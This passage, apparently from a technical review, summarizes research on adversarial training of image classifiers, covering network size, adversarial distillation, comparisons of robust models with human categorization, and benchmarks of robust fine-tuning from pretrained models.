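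A larger network can improve both clean accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't always reduce the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. When Hou and Liu replaced the ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-28-10 and trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.4% and accuracy under attack from 43.1% to 45.1%. The loss of clean accuracy relative to ordinary training fell from 11.0 to 9.0 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger network was again better on both measures, but the loss grew from 8.9 to 10.0 points because the extra size raised clean accuracy even more under ordinary training.

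The largest jump came from much bigger networks. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a WideResNet-94-16 in a study of scaling laws for adversarial training. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) reports that this model has 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A WideResNet-70-16 from 2021 has 64.2%. The two models come from different projects, so their sizes explain only part of the difference.

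Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, while those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. Newer architectures account for some of this increase. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong models, all trained at 4/255 and tested on the same 1,000 images.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
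|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 197 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

The models rank in the same order on clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and that order mostly follows size. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are equally large and differ by about two points under attack, which is a small difference with only 1,000 images. The ResNet-101 also had a shorter and simpler training recipe than the others. These results give little reason to credit attention with better robustness, and neither do those for the small ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which tied under attack once both used GELU.

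The first layers may matter too. Naman Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained ConvNeXts and ViTs with a convolutional stem, which uses small overlapping filters instead of patches. Bunzel reports that their ConvNeXt-B has the smallest gap of any robust ImageNet model, 1.0 point below the median normal model. That would put its clean accuracy at about 81.5%, nearly three points above the much larger ConvNeXt-L in the table, so Bunzel may have attributed another model's result to it.

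Nearly all the robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard were trained without extra data, so their results cannot show what adversarial training on web-scale datasets would achieve. They also provide little evidence about pretrained models fine-tuned to resist attacks.

### When a more robust teacher produces a worse student

Researchers also distil robust networks into smaller ones. In adversarial distillation, an attack alters each training image to fool the student, and the student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities on the altered image. Lee and Chung found that a more robust teacher can give worse guidance, contrary to what one would expect. They trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, using public models from RobustBench as teachers.

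| Teacher | Teacher under AutoAttack (%) | Student under AutoAttack (%) | Student's fall from its peak (points) | Attacks on the student that also fool the teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.9 | 52.2 | 0.2 | 98 |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 0.2 | 68 |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7 | 44.1 | 5.4 | 20 |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4 | 41.1 | 7.0 | 15 |

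The most robust teacher's student was eight points worse than the least robust teacher's. The worst student had the shallowest teacher in the table, and the Rebuffi teacher was large and worked well. Both results count against the usual explanation that a small student cannot imitate a much larger network.

All the poor teachers also gave very confident answers on images altered to fool the student, and their students overfitted, so accuracy under attack peaked during training and then fell. To test whether confidence was the cause, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the Rebuffi teacher's probabilities, which made its answers more confident. The student's predictions became steadily less stable, and the student overfitted more. Because this experiment changes only the teacher's outputs, it is stronger evidence than the comparison between teachers.

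*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), a later paper by the same team, traces the harm to particular training images. Lee and Chung trained 60 copies of each student network, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and looked for images that every copy misclassified under attack even at its best point in training. Out of 50,000 images, ResNet-18 had 5,217 of these, the small MobileNet-V2 had 8,979, and the larger WideResNet-34-10 had 1,559. Most of the images that the two smaller networks missed are therefore ones they cannot learn robustly, rather than images that are mislabelled or impossible to learn.

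A two-class example shows why a teacher's confidence matters on these images. Let s be the probability that the student gives the correct class, and t the teacher's. The slope of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z}=s-t .$$

If the student can't detect any useful feature in the image, its output s is 0.5. When the teacher's output t is also 0.5, the slope is zero and the student's weights don't change. When the teacher is confident, with t = 0.99, the slope is −0.49, and training pushes the student toward the teacher's output every time the image appears. The student can't use the feature that the teacher uses, so it can match the teacher's output only by memorizing noise in that image. An attacker can then exploit the noise in other images.

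Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a small network built so that it cannot detect one of two useful features. They then replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones. Students of a confident teacher got much worse under attack, while students of an unsure teacher stayed stable.

The result held for five distillation methods. Students of the confident teacher averaged 40.7% under AutoAttack and 84.3% on clean images. Students of the unsure teacher averaged 50.6% and 85.1%, so they were about ten points more robust with no loss of clean accuracy. These averages compare only two teachers, which differ in more than confidence, but the same pattern appeared in a wider set of public models. The teacher's uncertainty on unlearnable images predicted the student's robustness well, while the teacher's own robustness was a misleading predictor.

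### Do robust networks categorize as people do?

Adversarial training makes networks ignore changes that people barely see, so robust networks might also classify objects more like people do. Tsipras and colleagues found some support for this. The pixels that most affect a robust model's loss trace recognizable parts of the object, whereas for an ordinary model they look more like noise.

Reznik and colleagues tested the idea with images designed to make robust models disagree. They took the ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L described above, two at a time, and gave each model in the pair a different target class, such as lion and race car. A search program then adjusted the inputs of an image generator to minimize

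$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x),$$

which is small only if the first model is confident of class A and the second of class B. The generator kept the results looking roughly like objects. This produced 1,008 images, and ten people per image chose between the two classes.

On images designed to make one model disagree with another, the four models matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. The models' agreement with people stayed near 50% even on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

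These figures make the models look worse than they are. The two models in a pair always disagree, so each person's choice matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four models has to be 50%. The informative result is that no model scored far above the others, as one could have if it divided the categories as people do.

Seventeen other robust models from RobustBench provide a fairer test because they were not used to make the images. Their choices matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time on average, while people's choices matched each other's 81.3% of the time. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%. Neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under attack predicted which models matched people most often, although 17 similar models are too few to rule out a modest link.

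The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, since Reznik and colleagues chose images that confuse models of this kind. They also tested no ordinarily trained models, so their experiment cannot show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to human judgement. An earlier study by Golan and colleagues (2020), on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, suggests that it might, because people tended to agree with the robust model when it and an ordinary model disagreed about an image.

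## Pretrained models fine-tuned to resist perturbations

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, but many practical tasks have only a few thousand labelled images. Robust fine-tuning therefore starts from a pretrained model and uses adversarial training only when adapting it to the task. In a broad 2025 benchmark of this approach, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k's labels ranked first. ConvNeXts clearly beat plain ViTs, but Swin-B did at least as well as the ConvNeXt-B that had the same pretraining. The ranking also depends heavily on how the fine-tuning is done. In a follow-up study, a different training schedule moved one of six models from fifth place to first under attack.

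### The design of the benchmark

In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained models on six datasets, using every combination of two losses and three fine-tuning protocols. They tested each of the 1,440 resulting models on five kinds of image. The pretrained models have 5 to 90 million parameters and include convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids that use both convolution and attention.

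The two losses are classic adversarial training and TRADES, with the two TRADES terms weighted equally (λ = 1). Both use images that a ten-step attack has altered within the limit of 4/255. The three protocols are full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs.

The datasets cover aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, everyday objects and satellite images, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. The five kinds of test image are clean images, images with common corruptions of medium severity, and images attacked under three limits. One is the 4/255 limit used in training. The other two limit the overall size of the change (ℓ₂) and the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ₁), to test whether robustness carries over to attacks not used in training.

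### How thirty accuracies become one score

Each combination of model, loss and protocol has 30 accuracies, one for each of five kinds of image in each of six datasets. The sum score is their total, and the average accuracy used below is that total divided by 30. The winning ConvNeXt-B had a sum score of 19.79, or an average accuracy of 66.0%.

The Borda score uses ranks instead. Within each protocol, it ranks the 80 combinations of model and loss on each of the 30 tests and gives each combination one point for every combination ranked below it. The winner had 2,281 of a possible 2,370 points, so its average rank was about fourth.

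Three of the five kinds of image are adversarial, so attacks make up 60% of both scores. The published tables don't list the kinds separately, so they can't show which family leads on clean images or under each attack. Heuillet and colleagues do report that the ranking on clean images was most similar to the ranking on corrupted images and least similar to the ranking under ℓ₁ attacks.

A model that has learned almost nothing can also get a high Borda score. With linear probing, an EfficientNet-B0 ranked ninth of 80 with an average accuracy of 3.3%. This is probably because most ordinary models fall to nearly 0% under attack when only their last layer has been trained. A model that gives almost every image the same label keeps its chance-level accuracy under attack, so it ranks above them.

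### ConvNeXts against transformers

Full fine-tuning for 50 epochs worked far better than the protocols that used less compute. Its best average accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 30.4% for linear probing and 25.8% for 5 epochs of full fine-tuning.

After 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-B models with different pretraining took six of the top ten places by Borda score. Two hybrids and two transformers (EVA02-B and Swin-B) took the other four. A convolutional network also came first on each of the six datasets. But other convolutional networks did badly. ResNet-50 ranked 64th and 65th with the two losses, and EfficientNet-B0 came last.

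The next table compares models of similar size with the same type of pretraining. The figures are average accuracies in percent, calculated from the sum scores.

| Pretraining | Models compared | ConvNeXt, TRADES | Transformer, TRADES | ConvNeXt, classic | Transformer, classic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T | 52.0 | 33.3 | 47.3 | 34.4 |
| ImageNet labels | ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B | 54.7 | 41.7 | 48.0 | 37.7 |
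| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B | 56.7 | 60.2 | 50.4 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B | 56.7 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 25.0 |
| CLIP on LAION-2B | ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B | 64.7 | 42.8 | 51.4 | 28.5 |

ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by at least 10 points in every comparison, but Swin-B beat ConvNeXt-B with both losses. By Borda score, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B were practically tied (2,001 to 1,990 with TRADES). The benchmark supports choosing ConvNeXt over a plain ViT for small datasets, but it doesn't show that convolution is better than attention in general.

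Results for the older pair of models show the same pattern. With pretraining on ImageNet labels, ResNet-50 did better than DeiT-S under TRADES (29.6% against 22.9%) but worse under classic adversarial training (26.3% against 28.0%).

TRADES raised the winning ConvNeXt-B's average from 53.3% to 66.0%. Some of this gain may come from clean accuracy, since TRADES, unlike classic adversarial training, trains directly on clean images.

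### Pretraining data, objective and size

Comparing versions of the same architecture removes the differences between families. The table gives average accuracy in percent after 50 epochs with TRADES.

| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 54.7 | 41.7 |
| ImageNet-21k labels | 66.0 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 56.7 | 25.9 |
| CLIP on LAION-2B | 64.7 | 42.8 |
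| CLIP, then labelled ImageNet images | 48.8 | 50.8 |
| Masked autoencoder on ImageNet | not tested | 36.4 |
| DINO on ImageNet | not tested | 17.8 |

Switching the pretraining data from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k raised ConvNeXt-B's average by 11 points and lowered ViT-B's by 11. Training a CLIP model further on labelled images lowered the result for ConvNeXt-B and raised it for ViT-B. Because the two architectures responded in opposite ways, the benchmark can't support a general rule about which pretraining data are best.

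The effect of the pretraining objective is easier to isolate because three ViT-Bs were pretrained on the same ImageNet images, although their training recipes still differ. Pretraining with class labels gave the best result, followed by the masked autoencoder and then DINO.

The benefit of a larger model depended on the pretraining data. Going from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B added 2.7 points after pretraining on ImageNet but almost 16 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

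### Tuning, random seeds and attack strength

Heuillet and colleagues gave every configuration the same tuning budget, 140 minutes on one GPU, which is fair in computing time but gave the larger models fewer trials. The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the variation between runs is unknown. The test sets have 420 to 1,000 images, which gives the average accuracy a standard error of at most about 0.7 points. So the sampling of test images can't explain gaps of 10 points, but an unlucky choice of learning rate could.

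The attacks may also be weaker than standard AutoAttack, which counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds. The paper's appendix describes switching to the next attack with each new image, which seems to mean that only one of the four is used on each image. If so, the adversarial accuracies are higher than the standard test would give, and they aren't comparable with those on RobustBench.

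### How the training schedule changes the ranking

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with several of the same authors, suggests that the fine-tuning method can matter more than the choice of model. The researchers adversarially fine-tuned six ordinary pretrained models on five small datasets and found that attacking at full strength from the first epoch often prevents a model from learning the task. A Swin-B trained this way on aircraft images reached only 7.7% clean accuracy.

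Their remedy is to start with ordinary fine-tuning and then strengthen the attack gradually. For a target limit ε_g and 50 epochs of training, the limit in epoch t is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\[2pt] \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-12}{25} & 12\le t<37\\[4pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge 37.\end{cases}$$

With a target of 4/255, the perturbation limit is 0.8/255 in epoch 17 and reaches the target in epoch 37. The gradual increase is essential. When the attack jumped to full strength at epoch 12, a Swin-B ended with 1.9% clean accuracy on cars, compared with 84.7% under the gradual schedule.

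The table gives average accuracy in percent over the five datasets. The attack is a ten-step one at 4/255.

| Model | Clean, fixed limit | Attacked, fixed limit | Clean, gradual limit | Attacked, gradual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.1 | 37.6 | 84.1 | 45.7 |
| Swin-B | 56.4 | 32.1 | 79.8 | 39.5 |
| ViT-B | 37.3 | 16.9 | 71.0 | 22.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 17.0 | 67.8 | 20.1 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 24.1 | 14.4 | 80.7 | 49.1 |
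| CLIP ViT-B | 12.7 | 5.7 | 73.8 | 39.1 |

Gradually raising the perturbation limit during training moved CLIP ConvNeXt-B from fifth to first place under attack. The larger benchmark kept the limit fixed, so its ranking may partly reflect which models can tolerate strong attacks early in training.

With the gradual schedule, the ordinary ConvNeXt-B had the highest average accuracy on clean images, and CLIP ConvNeXt-B had the highest average under attack. But on each of the five datasets, whichever of the two was more accurate on clean images was also more accurate under attack. CLIP ConvNeXt-B was more accurate on cars and aircraft, where its lead was much larger under attack than on clean images.

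On the dog breed dataset, ViT-B was more accurate than CLIP ViT-B on clean images (70.7% versus 63.2%) but less accurate under attack (15.7% versus 20.9%). The two models have the same architecture, so the reversal probably comes from their pretraining, which differed in data and objective.

Ngnawé and colleagues also report the average accuracy over all limits from zero to the target, which they call expected robustness:

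$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon(f)\,d\varepsilon .$$

With a maximum perturbation of 4/255, the gradual schedule improved expected robustness for all 30 model-dataset pairs, although the fixed limit gave higher accuracy against attacks of that maximum size in nine of them. For Swin-B on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, the gradual schedule reduced accuracy by 0.8 points under the strongest attack but raised it by 5.5 points on clean images, so expected robustness rose from 69.2% to 72.0%.

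These results don't seem to depend on a weak attack. In four checks with Swin-B trained on the gradual schedule, accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower under the full AutoAttack than under the ten-step attack.

### Starting from an adversarially trained model

An adversarially pretrained model resists attacks before fine-tuning begins. In the benchmark by Heuillet and colleagues, such models ranked in the top four places by Borda score after 5 epochs of fine-tuning and in the top eight with linear probing. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, the best of them ranked ninth.

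All the adversarially pretrained models used ImageNet, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary models pretrained on the same images. The table shows average accuracy in percent after 50 epochs with TRADES.

| Architecture | Ordinary pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 22.9 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6 | 32.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 | 49.0 |
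| ViT-B | 41.7 | 30.9 |

Adversarial pretraining nearly doubled DeiT-S's average but lowered ViT-B's by 11 points. Four of the five adversarially pretrained models come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), which found that minor changes in architecture and training scheme significantly affected robustness. Such differences may also affect the results in the table.

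The average also obscures differences in accuracy under attack, which Ngnawé and colleagues report separately. On Caltech256, a ViT-B with ordinary pretraining and a gradual schedule reached 78.7% on clean images and 41.7% under attack. An adversarially pretrained ViT-B with a fixed limit matched its clean accuracy and reached 57.7% under attack. On aircraft, two ConvNeXt-Bs had almost the same clean accuracy (78.4% and 78.3%), but the ordinary one scored 38.0% under attack, while the adversarially pretrained one scored 62.0% despite having less pretraining data. A better schedule can therefore restore clean accuracy for models with ordinary pretraining, but adversarial pretraining still gives a large advantage under attack.

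Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, made an even stronger case for adversarial pretraining. They tested full fine-tuning and five methods that update only part of the model, at the harder perturbation limit of 8/255. With ordinary pretraining, none of these partial methods exceeded 20% accuracy under attack on Caltech256, and linear probing stayed below 5%. Starting from CLIP instead did not help. Full fine-tuning worked best for ordinary models, but it still did worse than full fine-tuning from an adversarially pretrained model.

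With adversarial pretraining, linear probing became the most robust method on Caltech256, probably because it leaves the robust features unchanged. Hua and colleagues then trained the output layer adversarially before fine-tuning the rest, much as LP-FT does for ordinary fine-tuning. Compared with starting from a random output layer, this raised clean accuracy by 3.9 points and accuracy under attack by 2.4, averaged over five datasets. The extra stage need not take long. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that using PGD in both stages took 4.2 times as long as using a single-step attack, and improved robustness by only 0.08 points at 4/255 and 1.22 at 8/255.

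Some theory also supports adversarial pretraining. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. After adversarial pretraining, a sufficiently deep model approaches the best possible robustness on new tasks using only clean examples. Ordinary pretraining can't achieve this even with unlimited data. The tasks involve simple clouds of points, so the proof doesn't show whether the result holds for photographs.

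The choice of fine-tuning images may also matter for CLIP. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) found that adversarial fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive loss brought no benefit on ImageNet but improved robustness with web images and their captions. With 100,000 such pairs, a CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 56.1% accuracy on clean images and 33.6% under AutoAttack across 14 datasets. Perturbations were limited to 1/255, a quarter of the limit in the larger benchmark.
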